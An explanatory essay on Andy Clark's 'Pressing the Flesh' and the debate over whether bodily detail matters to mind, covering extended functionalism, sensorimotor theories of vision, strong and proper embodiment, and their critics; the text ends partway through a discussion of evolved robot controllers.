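# Andy Clark's "Pressing the Flesh" (2008): does bodily detail matter for mind?

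## What is the disagreement that Clark describes?

Embodied cognition is a research programme in psychology, robotics and philosophy that explains thinking and perceiving by studying the whole body at work in its surroundings. Older cognitive science looked for the mind almost entirely in the brain's computations. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, embodied approaches emerged in the 1980s. By the early 2000s there were many, and it was hard to say what they shared beyond the conviction that the body matters to the mind.

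That conviction can mean at least two things, and Andy Clark, a philosopher now at the University of Sussex who had helped to build the programme, argued that the two can conflict. In *Pressing the Flesh*, Clark (2008) describes one group of theorists who hold that the fine details of a creature's body shape its mind in a way that nothing else could. A second group treats the body as one partner in an "equal-partners dance between brain, body and world", so that what the mind is like depends on the balance of the whole system. The first view implies that a creature with a very different body could not have quite our kind of mind, while the second allows that it could if the rest of the system made up the difference.

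Clark's names for the two views differ between versions of the paper. In a manuscript that the University of Edinburgh keeps online, he calls them the Constitutive Contribution Claim and Extended Functionalism. In the article published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in January 2008, he calls them the Special Contribution Story and the Larger Mechanism Story, the names that later writers use. The manuscript is probably the older text, since Clark's 2006 preprint already has the abstract of the published article. Clark also reworked the material for his 2008 book *Supersizing the Mind*, whose ninth chapter includes sections titled "A Tension Revealed" and "What Bodies Are". Critics of the book are therefore often answering the paper too.

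### Functionalism and the extended mind

The second view is based on functionalism, which holds that a state is mental because of the role it plays in a system, not because of what it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is whatever internal state tends to be caused by injury and tends to cause distress and avoidance. Philosophers, led by Hilary Putnam, took up the idea in the 1960s because the main alternative identified each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state, which seemed to imply that anything built differently could not have a mind.

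In the manuscript, Clark explains the idea with software. A PC and a Mac can both run Windows although their hardware differs. They share a pattern of transitions, so that given a certain input and internal state, each machine moves to the corresponding next state and gives the corresponding output. If minds are like that, the same kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

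The definition allows the system to extend beyond the skull. In 1998 Clark and David Chalmers used this to argue for the extended mind, the thesis that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind. Their best-known case concerns Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes in a notebook what he would otherwise have to remember. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that it is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto also wants to visit, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* entry, the argument relies on a parity principle, which holds that a process that would count as cognitive in the head counts as cognitive wherever it happens. On this argument, the notebook's entries are among Otto's beliefs because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

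Extended functionalism is functionalism about these wider systems. It broadens multiple realizability, because the parts that play the roles can differ in location as well as in material.

### Causes and constituents

Bodies matter to minds in some ways that are too obvious to argue about. Clark points out in the manuscript that knowing how to row involves knowing what to do with one's arms and legs. The concept of a chair reflects the shapes that people can sit on. Creatures with different bodies would think differently about boats and furniture. No serious theorist of mind has ever denied this, so proponents of the embodied programme need to have found something less expected.

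A discovery that some bodily process is part of a mental state would qualify. But the philosopher Ned Block suspects that embodiment theorists often claim to have discovered this when they have only found a cause of the mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a scone. Baking powder makes the scone rise and is also an ingredient, whereas the hot oven makes it rise but isn't part of it. Everyone accepts that turning the head changes what a person sees. Block's question is whether the movement is part of seeing, like the baking powder in the scone, or only helps to cause it, like the oven.

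Clark admits that the distinction between causes and constituents has problems, but he thinks the demand is fair. In the manuscript he offers a test for the strongest constitutive claim, which is that some bodily fact belongs to the very idea of having a certain experience. If that is right, nobody who has the case clearly in view should be able to imagine the experience staying the same while the bodily fact changes. He compares this to the old claim that memory is part of what it is to be a person. Memory certainly plays a causal part in how persons develop, but the stronger claim is doubtful because people can describe cases in which one is present without the other.

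The test is severe, and a bodily process that fails it might still be part of what human seeing actually consists in, even though some other arrangement is easy to picture. People can at least seem to imagine water that is not H2O, even though water is H2O. Clark allows for a middle case between mere causes and conceptual ties, where a bodily process carries out some of the steps of a mental process. He describes this weaker sort of constitution as "as it happens being part of the apparatus that implements".

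Clark therefore replies to Block that we may learn something surprising about the mind even if the body's role is merely causal. He also finds the strong claim plausible for a small range of experiences, mostly to do with space and orientation.

### Two stories about the body

Skorburg's *Pragmatism, Embodiment, and Extension* quotes the published definitions from pages 39 and 40 of Clark's article. According to the Special Contribution Story, particular facts about the human body make "a special and ineliminable contribution to our mental states and properties". According to the Larger Mechanism Story, pieces of the body and the world can sometimes be "proper parts of larger mechanisms whose states and overall operating profile determine", or help determine, which mental states a person has.

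The manuscript defines the first view using the phrase "in some sense constitutive", which the published version replaces with "special and ineliminable". The published wording is vaguer but easier to defend against Block, since something can be special even if it is only a cause. For the first view to conflict with anything, "special" has to mean that no differently built body could make the same contribution. Lawrence Shapiro and Alva Noë defend versions of this claim for perception, and George Lakoff and Mark Johnson do so for concepts.

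The two stories are easy to confuse because both give the body an active part in thinking, and both imply that a scientist who studies only the brain will miss part of how thinking works. Clark regards them as consistent as they stand. A mental process could be spread over brain, body and world and also depend on quirks of human anatomy that nothing else could replace.

But showing that the body is part of the process does not show that it is irreplaceable. A battery is part of a torch, but another battery of the same voltage will do just as well. In the manuscript Clark accuses Shapiro of missing this. On Clark's reading, Shapiro starts from the fact that bodily structures and movements can take part in information processing, and concludes that two creatures need the same structures and movements to be in the same mental state.

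The two stories differ on what happens to a creature's mental states when its body changes but the rest of the system adjusts to keep the overall pattern of processing the same. The Larger Mechanism Story implies that the mental states also stay the same, because something else now does what the body did. The Special Contribution Story implies that at least some of them change, however well everything else adjusts. Extended functionalism treats the body as part of the mind's machinery and, by the same reasoning, as replaceable. Clark eventually defines the body itself by what it does.

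### The block-copying experiment

Clark's model case for the Larger Mechanism Story is an experiment on copying coloured blocks. Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997), in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, divided a computer screen into a model pattern, a supply of loose blocks, and a workspace for building the copy. Participants moved the blocks with a mouse, one at a time, while the experimenters tracked their eye movements. The only instruction was to work as quickly as possible.

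Somebody who memorised the eight-block pattern two blocks at a time, which is well within what people can hold in mind, would need to look at the model only four times. Participants looked about ten times on average, or 1.3 times per block, and sometimes as many as 18 times. The most common routine among the seven participants was to look at the model, pick up a block, look at the model again and put the block down. Ballard and colleagues infer that participants got the colour from the first look and the position from the second. This routine took about three seconds per block, against one and a half for a block that the participant placed without looking back.

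Two variations of the experiment are evidence against the idea that the eyes were idling while the hand caught up, or that people were double-checking a shaky memory. When all the blocks had the same colour, so that participants could remember whole shapes, the looks fell to 0.7 per block. When the experimenters moved the model and the copy 70 degrees apart, so that each look took more effort, the looks fell to 1.0 per block. A shaky memory should have led to more checking over the longer distance. In *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, Pelz sensibly concludes that people do use memory in this task, and balance it against looking according to the effort each takes.

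In a further test with three participants, the computer changed the colour of a block in the model while the participant's eyes were jumping towards it. The participants mostly did not notice. Clark takes this to show that people store one item per glance, either the colour or the position of the next block.

The size of the effect depended on when the change came. If the change affected the next block and came before the participant had picked anything up, the time spent looking at the model rose by only about 50 milliseconds. If it came when the participant was already holding a block, the rise was 129 milliseconds. The participant would then usually find a neighbouring block in the model that matched the colour of the held block and put the held block in that place instead, without noticing that anything had changed. So participants did remember a colour for as long as they needed it.

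Ballard and colleagues compare a shift of gaze to a computer program switching to a different memory address. The pattern stays on the screen, and people look at each item when the task requires it. They write that eye movements, head movements and memory load "trade off against each other in a ...", so people can look again instead of remembering. Clark sees this as functionalism on a larger scale, because it breaks a task into simpler operations, some of which are carried out by eye movements. Skorburg adds that the explanation requires something to store the colours and positions, but it doesn't matter whether that store is made of silicon or carbon.

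Ballard and colleagues open their article by calling the particular form of the human body "a vital constraint" on intelligent behaviour, which sounds much more like the Special Contribution Story. Their data give that claim little support. Nobody in the experiment had an unusual body, and the trade-offs suggest the opposite, since participants replaced eye movements with memory as soon as the movements became more demanding, and still copied the pattern. Memory can therefore substitute for the bodily operation, at least for getting this task done. The experiment does not show whether the two ways of copying feel the same to the person.

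A published commentary, *Are multiple fixations necessarily deictic?* (1997), similarly argues that a brain without a body could use the same pointing strategy. It also suggests that people look so often because the task is new to them. The results with single-colour blocks partly rebut this suggestion, because that task was just as new and people looked about half as often. But those results don't show what someone would do after practising on a thousand patterns.

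### Does the mind extend, or does it use tools?

One can accept all of these results and still deny that anyone's mind extends to the screen. The critics who reviewed *Supersizing the Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* ask why Ballard's work should not simply show that minds inside the head are skilled at using the environment in place of detailed internal representations. On this view, using the environment doesn't make it part of the mind, just as using a hammer doesn't make it part of the arm. Ayala uses the example of a corkscrew to make the sceptic's case in *Superfunctionalizing the Mind*.

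Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have turned the complaint into a general objection. They say that something is not part of a cognitive process just because it interacts causally with that process, and they call the mistaken inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, a spinning bowling ball interacts with the surface of the alley, but the spinning does not extend into the alley.

Defenders of extension reply that they never meant that just any interaction counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone working out a paragraph on paper. The scratching of the pencil is an effect of the writing but contributes nothing to it, while the marks on the page feed back into what the writer thinks next. The model pattern in the block experiment is like the marks. Ayala reports another reply, that sceptics who demand a special justification already assume that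 minds belong in heads. She also points out that Clark gives no account of what makes a process mental. Without one, it is hard to see how the experiment could decide the question, because both readings predict the same eye movements.

The tension Clark describes arises whether or not the mind extends beyond the head. Someone who thinks the mind is in the head can still ask whether it would stay the same if a different body supplied the same brain processes with the same information. An old-fashioned functionalist will say yes, for much the same reasons as Clark, and a defender of the Special Contribution Story will say no.

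## Does a mind like ours require a body like ours?

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro thinks that a mind like ours does require a body like ours, and he bases his case mainly on perception. In *The Mind Incarnate* (2004), he argues against the separability thesis, his name for the view that a humanlike mind could exist in a very unhumanlike body. He instead defends the embodied mind thesis, which holds that minds "profoundly reflect the bodies in which they are contained".

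When someone moves her head from side to side, nearby objects shift across her view more than distant ones, so she can tell which are closer. Block would ask whether the movement is part of seeing or only helps cause it. Shapiro counts the movement as part of the visual processing, just as much as the brain's comparison of the images from the two eyes.

Hearing may be a clearer example. *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme* (Shapiro 2007) explains that ears that are further apart generally give sharper hearing. The density of the head matters too, because sounds of different frequencies travel through it differently. The auditory system relies on both facts without having to represent either, as a spring scale can weigh an apple without containing a description of its spring. Shapiro concludes that an organism with a non-human body will have a non-human psychology of sight and hearing.

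### Flicker

Clark points out that Shapiro's statement "human vision needs a human body" could mean several things. It might mean only that the human brain's procedures take advantage of how the human body is built, which Clark does not dispute. It might mean that a creature needs our arrangement of eyes to make the visual discriminations we make. Or it might mean that a differently built creature could make the same discriminations, but depth would look different to it.

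Clark imagines a creature called Flicker, whose single eye moves very rapidly from one side of its face to the other, to show that other eyes could make the same discriminations. Human depth perception works partly by comparing two images from slightly different positions. Flicker's eye could take both images in turn, so with some changes to its neural control and later processing, Flicker could run the same basic depth algorithm as we do. Clark compares this to a fast computer that does one thing at a time but simulates a machine that does many at once.

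Flicker shows that the algorithm does not require two eyes, but it still requires a body that can move an eye far enough to get two usefully different views, and fast enough that the scene hardly changes in between. Shapiro could also object that Flicker's procedure isn't ours, since it has to store one image while it collects the other. Whether the two procedures count as the same depends on how finely we describe them. Clark needs the coarser description, but he does not explain why it is the right one for deciding whether two creatures have the same kind of mind.

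Shapiro is less confident in 2007 than his book might suggest. He says that embodiment theorists still need to explain why traditional cognitive science can't accommodate their findings. A traditionalist could, for instance, treat head density as information that the auditory system encodes when it locates a sound.

Andersen (2007), in *Functionalism and embodied, embedded mind*, takes Clark's side at greater length. She calls Shapiro's position the body-detail model and argues that none of the research projects he cites justifies the conclusion that a human mind needs a humanlike body. On her account, the findings are compatible with functionalism and fit Clark's picture of the body as part of a larger system. Clark supervised this master's thesis at Edinburgh, so it is not an independent assessment. But its strategy is sensible, because Shapiro's conclusion is much stronger than the observation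 that human perception uses human anatomy.

This leaves open how depth would look to Flicker. A possible compromise is that bodily detail matters specially to conscious experience but not to thinking in general. Clark rejects this because he doubts that every detail of the body affects experience either.

### The straight line and the curved eye

The theory Clark has in mind comes from the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë. They propose in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001) that seeing is a way of exploring the world and consists in the skilled use of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways sensory input changes as the perceiver moves. For example, blinking blanks out what we see but doesn't affect what we hear, and walking forwards makes the image on the retina expand. On their theory, a perceiver's practical grasp of such regularities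 gives visual experience its character. The perceiver need not be moving at the time, so someone who becomes paralysed can still see.

Their best example is a long, straight, horizontal line. When a person looks at its midpoint, the line's image forms a great arc on the inside of the eyeball. If she then looks at a point above the line, the curvature of the image changes, and on a flattened-out retina the line would now be curved. The pattern of activity in the visual cortex also changes, from a thick band that tapers at the ends to a thin banana shape, but the line still looks straight to her.

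A traditional theory would have to suppose that the brain corrects the distortion somewhere. O'Regan and Noë think no correction is necessary, because the distortion follows a rule that the perceiver has mastered. On their view, having mastered that rule is part of seeing the line as straight.

A different rule applies when the eye moves along the line. If the line is endless, its image keeps falling on the same receptors, and the pattern in the cortex does not change. This follows from what a straight line is, so it would be true even if the retina were corrugated or the optic nerve scrambled. A creature with a corrugated retina could therefore use the same rule to detect straightness. But its rule for looking away from the line would differ from ours, and O'Regan and Noë hold that both rules contribute to the experience. The creature could therefore see that the line was straight without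 having quite our experience of it. Noë drew the general conclusion in his 2004 book *Action in Perception*: "To perceive like us, it follows, you must have a body like ours."

Clark is not convinced that the example shows anything about what experience consists in. It may only show how brains like ours get the information that a line is straight, and another brain might get it differently.

Clark and Josefa Toribio had already raised a further problem in *Sensorimotor chauvinism?* (2002). They imagine a being whose eyes jump from point to point slightly faster than ours. Some of its sensorimotor contingencies will differ from ours, so O'Regan and Noë seem to imply that its experience differs too. The being may see things a little sooner, but it is unclear why they should look any different. People can't tell some shades of colour apart, and small differences in eye movement might likewise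 go unfelt. Clark (2002), in *Is Seeing All It Seems?*, defines sensorimotor chauvinism as "the premature welding of experiential contents to very specific details" of our bodies and senses.

Clark suggests that conscious seeing mainly serves reasoning, planning and deliberate action. He draws on David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's hypothesis that the brain has two partly separate visual systems, one for conscious perception and one for the fine control of movement. If that is right, many details of how the eyes move may never affect experience.

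In the same paper, Clark describes an experiment that shows how much can change at the eye without anyone noticing. A computer tracked people's eyes as they read and filled the page with junk letters, except for a window of about 18 characters that moved with their gaze. The readers reported seeing an ordinary, stable page of text. However, the experiment changed the page, not the readers' eyes. O'Regan and Noë can also accept the result, since they think people see only what they are attending to.

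In their reply to Clark and Toribio, O'Regan and Noë say that the answer depends on the level of description. Paul Bach-y-Rita's sensory substitution device, which turns a camera's picture into a pattern of touch on the skin, uses neither the eyes nor the brain's visual pathways. They are still willing to call this a kind of seeing if it is described coarsely enough. Very different creatures can therefore have experiences that are alike to an important degree, but O'Regan and Noë insist that differences in the body will make some difference to experience. They agree with functionalists that the material of the brain doesn't matter in itself, but disagree with them about whether a different body could have the same pattern of inputs and outputs. Noë repeats the reply in his 2004 book, saying that differently embodied beings may have experiences similar enough to ours to count as visual.

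This deals with the worry that the theory denies sight to creatures unlike us, but it doesn't explain why every difference in sensorimotor contingencies, however slight, must affect experience. When Clark asked him about this, Noë said that nobody could have exactly the same experience without the same underlying sensorimotor exercise. Clark replies that this may be true, but he can't see why it must be, or how anyone could know it at present. The straight-line example doesn't help decide the question, because it shows that the regularities differ between eyes without showing that each difference is felt.

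Clark thinks that differences in later processing could cancel the mental effect of a difference in body. Two beings with very different senses might pass through the same sequence of states that determine experience, because the brain of one compensates for its unusual eyes. Some differences at the eye might not need compensation, because they don't change the signals that reach the rest of the brain. A theory on which sensorimotor contingencies alone determine experience rules out both possibilities.

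### Floating spheres

George Lakoff, a linguist, and Mark Johnson, a philosopher, make a similar case about concepts. They argue that people understand most things through metaphor, by comparing them to something more familiar. This account would be circular unless people grasped some basic concepts without metaphor, and Lakoff and Johnson think that these come from the body. People have the concepts of up and down because they stand upright and have to work to stay that way. They then use these concepts to think about happiness, as when they say that someone's spirits rose or sank.

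Lakoff and Johnson say that nobody would have the concepts of front and back if everyone were a stationary sphere, floating in some medium and perceiving equally in all directions. Shapiro quotes a related example of theirs, in which a spherical being that has never experienced gravity tries to make sense of "up". Such a being could not think of happiness as up, so they conclude that its concept of happiness would differ from ours.

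Clark replies that what a creature learns from experience depends on its surroundings and its brain as well as its body. Changes in the surroundings or the brain might therefore give a differently shaped creature the same concepts. The example of the spheres supports him, because they live without gravity as well as without heads and feet. A sphere that lived on a planet and fell when unsupported would soon find the concept "up" useful.

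Experiments also suggest that the body affects how people understand language. Shapiro reports that Michael Kaschak and Arthur Glenberg found that people have more difficulty with sentences describing actions that human bodies are not suited to. But Lakoff and Johnson need more than difficulty; they need something closer to an inability to understand such sentences.

Clark makes the general point behind these replies on page 42 of the published article, in a passage Skorburg quotes. Our experience very probably depends on peculiarities of the human body, but it doesn't follow that "only a creature thus embodied could have those very experiences". At most, it follows that creatures like us would not have those experiences without those peculiarities, if everything else stayed the same.

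Noë gives the example of a plane taking off. Its nose can seem to passengers to rise in their field of view, although it stays in the same place there because they are tilting with the plane. The illusion occurs because the balance organs of the inner ear detect the tilt and affect what the passengers see. People without working balance organs would presumably not have the illusion, but a creature that detected tilt in some other way might.

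### Space, orientation and presence

Clark accepts that a few kinds of experience are tied to action by more than cause and effect. In the manuscript he asks the reader to imagine creatures who experience the world as upside down but never make a wrong move. They are never surprised when their actions succeed, and they can plan and carry out difficult climbs. Clark doubts that anyone can really imagine this. If the creatures reach up whenever they want something above them, and always plan accordingly, it is hard to say in what sense they see the world upside down.

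After people have worn inverting spectacles for a while, the world looks the right way up to them again, which suggests that perceived orientation follows successful action. The adaptation can be uneven, though. O'Regan and Noë discuss a wearer for whom the world in general had come to look normal while licence plates still looked reversed.

Clark finds similar cases in hearing. Pete Mandik argues that we can't imagine hearing a sound as coming from a certain direction while having no idea how to turn or point towards it. In Rick Grush's example, someone who hears a siren pulsate is ready to tap a finger or nod in time with it. Grush thinks that a person who could not do anything like this would not be hearing the sound as pulsating, even if she knew by other means that it was. Research on telepresence, in which people operate distant equipment through cameras and controls, suggests to Clark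 that the sense of being present in a place also depends on being able to move one's sensors, get new input as a result, and act on what one finds.

This concession is of limited help to Shapiro and Noë, because the experiences depend on dispositions to act in certain ways, and many different bodies could support those dispositions. For example, a creature could keep time with a siren using a tail. Clark says he has found no reason to think that the same experience requires the same gross bodily form, even in these cases.

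The argument also relies heavily on what people can imagine. Clark allows for paralysis by appealing to dispositions, which someone can have without being able to act on them at the moment. A person who had never been able to move is a harder case. If she could hear a siren pulsate, Grush's claim would be false. Our difficulty in imagining this does not tell us whether she could hear it that way.

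### Strong embodiment

In *Stressing the Flesh*, a 2013 reply to Clark, Dempsey and Shani defend a version of the Special Contribution Story that they call strong embodiment, concentrating on conscious experience. Skorburg quotes their central claim, that "experience and embodiment are lawfully interdependent". The claim applies to coherent streams of consciousness in normal surroundings, where people can move freely. They do not mean that every momentary sensation needs a particular kind of body.

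Dempsey and Shani accept that changes in the brain or the surroundings could make up for a different body in brief, isolated episodes, by accident or under careful experimental control. They think Clark's extended functionalism requires this to happen throughout a conscious life, and they deny that it could.

Flicker illustrates their point. It might match our depth perception while looking at a still scene. But a person with dust in one eye can close that eye and go on seeing, whereas Flicker goes blind. It would need another mechanism to match us here, and more for rubbing its eye or squinting. Each addition would make Flicker's body more like ours.

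Dempsey and Shani say compensation always works this way. Either it stops the body from making its contribution, or it turns the body into another type of body. Both methods, they argue, show "just how privileged this contribution really is". Their later paper, *Three misconceptions concerning strong embodiment*, argues that when one physical system duplicates another's experience, it succeeds because someone has modified it to conform to the other. They allow that differently embodied creatures who can achieve many of the same ends may find similar meanings in the world, but they think this falls far short of identity.

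Dempsey and Shani's appeal to normal conditions does not refute Clark's claim that it is "in principle possible" for two beings with different bodies to go through the same experience-determining states. A law that holds in normal conditions can have exceptions in abnormal ones, and they admit that there may be some. The appeal does show that imaginary creatures are a poor guide to how experience works in actual people. Skorburg agrees, and Clark already grants on page 42 that human experience probably depends on many details of the human body.

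The argument about conforming is a more serious threat to Clark's view. If duplicating a whole conscious life required duplicating the body, then creatures with different bodies could not have the same conscious life, even in principle. But a body can conform to ours in function without conforming in anatomy. Flicker's eye conforms in function, since it delivers two views of the scene, but its anatomy is quite different. A functionalist would expect this sort of conformity. Dempsey and Shani can refute Clark only by showing that the anatomy must conform as well.

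Part of the disagreement is about what the word "body" covers. Clark says in a note to the manuscript that by "bodily" he means the gross physical body, excluding the brain and central nervous system. If an engineer rewired Flicker's brain to make up for its missing eye, Clark would count this as compensation for a bodily difference. Dempsey and Shani include neurophysiology among the things that have to conform, so they could describe the same rewiring as making Flicker's body more like ours.

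Their argument limits Clark's claim in practice but doesn't refute it in principle. It also leaves much of the Larger Mechanism Story intact. Skorburg thinks the core of that story is people's habit of using their surroundings to save mental effort, as they did in the block-copying experiment. People could do this whether or not a creature with another body could share their conscious life.

Clark has not shown that compensation could preserve a whole stream of experience either. He says that any broadly functionalist view of perceptual experience has to allow the possibility, which will not persuade someone who doubts functionalism about experience. He offers some further support in a later paper, *Spreading the Joy?*, where he argues that the machinery of consciousness is probably still in the head. If so, the rest of the body affects experience only through its effects on the brain, and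 a different body with the same effects would produce the same experience. But the mechanism that determines our experience would then be no larger than the brain.

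## What does a body do for thinking, and could something else do it?

Suppose an accountant has to add 478, 356 and 289. She adds 8, 6 and 9 in the right-hand column to get 23, writes a 3 below the line and puts a small 2 at the top of the next column. She adds that 2 to the 7, 5 and 8 to get 22, writes a 2 and carries a 2. The last column comes to 11, so the total is 1,123. She doesn't have to keep the carried digits in mind, because they are on the paper when she needs them.

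Clark describes an accountant, Ada, who works quickly through long tables of figures. She copies numbers onto a scratchpad and comes back to them, much as the participants in the block-copying experiment kept looking back at the model. Clark compares this to a computer moving data in and out of its central registers. Ada's brain may also keep some information, such as a rough running total that would expose a gross error, but her eyes, hand, paper and memory do the calculation together.

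Shapiro had doubted that "snakelike organisms" could share our kind of mind, so Clark next imagines a snake called Adder. Adder lies on a large touch screen, and each wriggle makes a symbol appear elsewhere on the screen, where Adder can read it by touch, as in Braille. To do Ada's sum, Adder would feel the 8, 6 and 9, wriggle to produce a 3 and a 2, and feel the 2 again at the next column. Adder follows the same procedure as Ada and divides the work between body and world in the same way.

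Odder does internally some of what the other two do by acting and perceiving. For instance, it might remember the carried 2 instead of writing it down. Clark thinks a functionalist can ignore this difference too. Traditional functionalists don't much care where in the brain an operation happens, and an extended functionalist need not care whether it happens inside or outside the skin. Clark accepts that Odder's senses are quite unlike Ada's. He claims only that the three are computationally equivalent as accountants.

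Clark uses the accountants to show why Shapiro cannot infer from a body's part in thinking that it is irreplaceable. Ada's eye movements take part in her sum, since she could not finish it if she lost them and nothing else changed. Yet Adder reaches 1,123 without eye movements, because touch plays the same role.

This shows Shapiro needs a further premise, but it doesn't show his conclusion is false. Someone who thinks Ada's and Adder's thoughts differ can accept the whole account of the symbols and still deny that the two are in the same mental state. Arithmetic is also the easiest case for Clark, because people designed written addition to work for anyone who can make and read marks, whereas human vision evolved together with human eyes.

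### Rubber mountings and fixed eyes

Clark thinks that bodies contribute a great deal to thinking, and that we can say exactly what they contribute, even if a snake's body would serve as well as Ada's.

One way a body contributes to thinking is by making problems easier. Clark's example is an industrial robot that fits small, finely made parts together. If its arms are rigid, it has to check each part's position by camera and correct it repeatedly. If the arms have flexible rubber mountings, they give a little in two directions, and a part that is only roughly in position slides into place without the many small corrections the robot would otherwise have to compute.

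The placement of sensors can save work in a similar way. Two eyes that stay a fixed distance apart supply views that differ by the same offset, so the brain's procedures can have the offset built in instead of recalculating it. The left and right index fingers move independently, but the relation between them still varies systematically.

The body is also where deliberate action first affects the world, and most of our senses move with it. When acting and sensing fit together smoothly, people seem to inhabit their bodies and don't feel that they are operating them. Finally, the body gives the brain access to pencils, paper and everything else that can take over part of a task. Clark compares this role to the corpus callosum's, the bundle of fibres that lets the two halves of the brain work together.

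Clark also suggests that, for the purposes of cognitive science, the body is whatever plays these roles. In humans, the thing that senses and acts also digests food and keeps itself warm, but he calls this "merely a contingent (and increasingly negotiable) fact about human embodiment" (p. 56). On this definition, a single intelligence could have a body in scattered pieces, a body in a virtual world, or several bodies. Clark cites a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in which Dennett's brain sits in a vat and controls his body by radio. The vat keeps the brain alive, but by Clark's definition the part that walks around is Dennett's body in the sense that matters for thinking.

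Clark offers this definition as a speculative way to resolve the tension between the two stories. It explains why the body seems special, since nothing else ordinarily does all these jobs at once. But it resolves the tension almost entirely in favour of the Larger Mechanism Story. By this definition, Ada and Adder have much the same kind of body, because each has something that senses, acts and uses external symbols. Shapiro's claim that a mind like ours needs a body like ours could then be true, but it would have nothing to do with anatomy. Clark also says the roles could be separated, but he doesn't say how many of them something must play to count as a body.

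### Is this just functionalism again?

The Notre Dame reviewers find it curious that Clark answers Shapiro by endorsing body-neutrality, Shapiro's name for the idea that a body's characteristics make no difference to the kind of mind it has. Embodied cognition was supposed to challenge that idea. The reviewers add that traditional functionalists would have no difficulty with minds outside heads, since they have long discussed Ned Block's thought experiment in which a nation's people, organised in the right way, realise a mind. Ayala similarly asks why Clark needs research on embodiment at all, if he could have reached the idea of the extended mind by taking functionalism one step further.

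Michael Wheeler, an ally of Clark's who defends extended functionalism, largely agrees. He says that extended minds were always implicit in functionalism, but people missed this because they assumed the machinery of the mind had to be in the head. In *Revolution, Reform, or Business as Usual?*, Wheeler (2014) admits that the view has "a peculiarly disembodied character", because it treats any particular body as just one way of implementing a mental process. He likens the view to the Russian revolution of 1905 rather than that of 1917.

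The objection is right about the philosophy, but it understates how much bodies matter on Clark's view. Without its rubber mountings, the robot would start dropping parts even if its program stayed the same. If Ada lost her hands, she would need a different method. So bodily differences affect the mind unless something else compensates for them. A psychologist who wants to know what Ada's brain is computing has to know what her eyes and hands are doing. Otherwise, the psychologist will conclude that her brain stores digits that are on the page. Ayala quotes a line from *Supersizing the Mind* that describes the lessons of embodiment in these practical terms, as "economy, efficiency and spreading the load". These lessons are useful for science, but they don't threaten functionalism or provide a new theory of what minds are.

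### The body that keeps itself going

Clark's list of roles leaves out staying alive. Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, think this is a serious mistake. They defend the enactive approach, on which cognition is something self-maintaining beings do to stay alive.

Their central concept is autonomy. A system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another to keep running, hold the system together as a unit, and determine how it can interact with its surroundings. A living cell is the standard example. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane that encloses them, and without the membrane the reactions would stop. The cell needs food from outside, but it regulates what comes in.

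Bacteria that swim towards sugar show how this is supposed to give rise to meaning. Sugar is food for a bacterium only because of how the bacterium's metabolism works, and more of it is better than less. Thompson and Stapleton say that self-production alone would not be enough, since it allows only for staying alive or dying. The organism must also be able to adjust its behaviour as its condition gets better or worse. Information-processing models leave all this out because they describe a system by its inputs and outputs. On the enactive view, any meaning their symbols have comes from an outside observer. Thompson and Stapleton reply to Clark that the body leads his equal-partners dance, because it is what makes the organism autonomous.

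They also complain that Clark's account of the body leaves out emotion. They cite a 2008 review by the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, who found that brain regions once regarded as emotional also take part in cognition, and vice versa. If emotion and cognition are that closely integrated, Clark can't treat thinking and the body's emotional responses as separate components.

Clark partly answers this question in a note to the manuscript. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had argued that bodily responses guide decisions by summing up past experience, as when an option that once turned out badly produces an uneasy feeling. Clark replies that such guidance requires some body, but not one of any specific type.

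The same reply works against much of the argument from autonomy. Adder is a living creature, so it meets the conditions for autonomy as easily as Ada does. If Thompson and Stapleton are right, thinkers must maintain themselves, but that doesn't show that they need hands or two forward-facing eyes. Thompson and Stapleton also state their conditions in terms of how processes are organised, and explicitly allow for autonomous systems other than cells. Their argument has more force against Clark's scattered and virtual bodies, because the parts that sense and act may not help keep anything alive.

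Whether it succeeds there depends on whether cognition requires autonomy, and Thompson and Stapleton say at the outset that they are not offering detailed arguments for the enactive approach. A functionalist could accept that Ada must be alive to add and still explain how she adds without mentioning her metabolism. The functionalist would then need another explanation of why her figures mean anything to her.

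Thompson and Stapleton also propose a stricter test for extended minds. Something outside the body is part of a cognitive system only if the person experiences the world through it, as a blind man feels the pavement at the end of his cane without attending to the cane. Ada's scratchpad may well fail this test, since she has to look at it to read her figures. Thompson and Stapleton raise the same doubt about Otto's notebook.

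### Proper embodiment

In *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* (2016), Mog Stapleton raises an objection that doesn't depend on the enactive theory of life. She argues that some details of our physiology matter fundamentally to cognition and consciousness, and that Clark's Larger Mechanism Story describes the mechanism too coarsely to include them. She calls this view proper embodiment and divides it into two claims.

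Internal embodiment is the claim that the "gooey" inside of the body matters to the mind, including the hormones, guts and heartbeat that embodied robotics usually ignores. Stapleton relies on Lisa Feldman Barrett and Moshe Bar's model of perception, in which the brain first makes a rough guess about what it is seeing and then fills in the details from past experience, including how the body felt at the time. Bodily feeling would then help shape perception from an early stage. It would also help explain why anything matters to us, which the usual functionalist account leaves unclear.

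Stapleton sees that this is not enough, because perhaps only the brain's representation of the gut matters, in which case something other than a gut could supply the same signals. She therefore adds particular embodiment, the claim that the details of how a system is built matter to its cognition. Her evidence comes from two experiments in artificial evolution, in which a computer generates many candidate designs, keeps and varies the better ones, and repeats this for many generations.

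In *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity*, Smith, Husbands and colleagues (2002) evolved controllers for a robot that had to find a white triangle in a black arena and ignore a white square. Some controllers were ordinary neural networks, in which each unit's activity depends on the units connected to it. In the others, called GasNets, each unit's activity also depended on the local concentration of a simulated gas, modelled on gases such as nitric oxide that carry signals in brains. Successful GasNets consistently evolved in fewer generations than successful ordinary networks.

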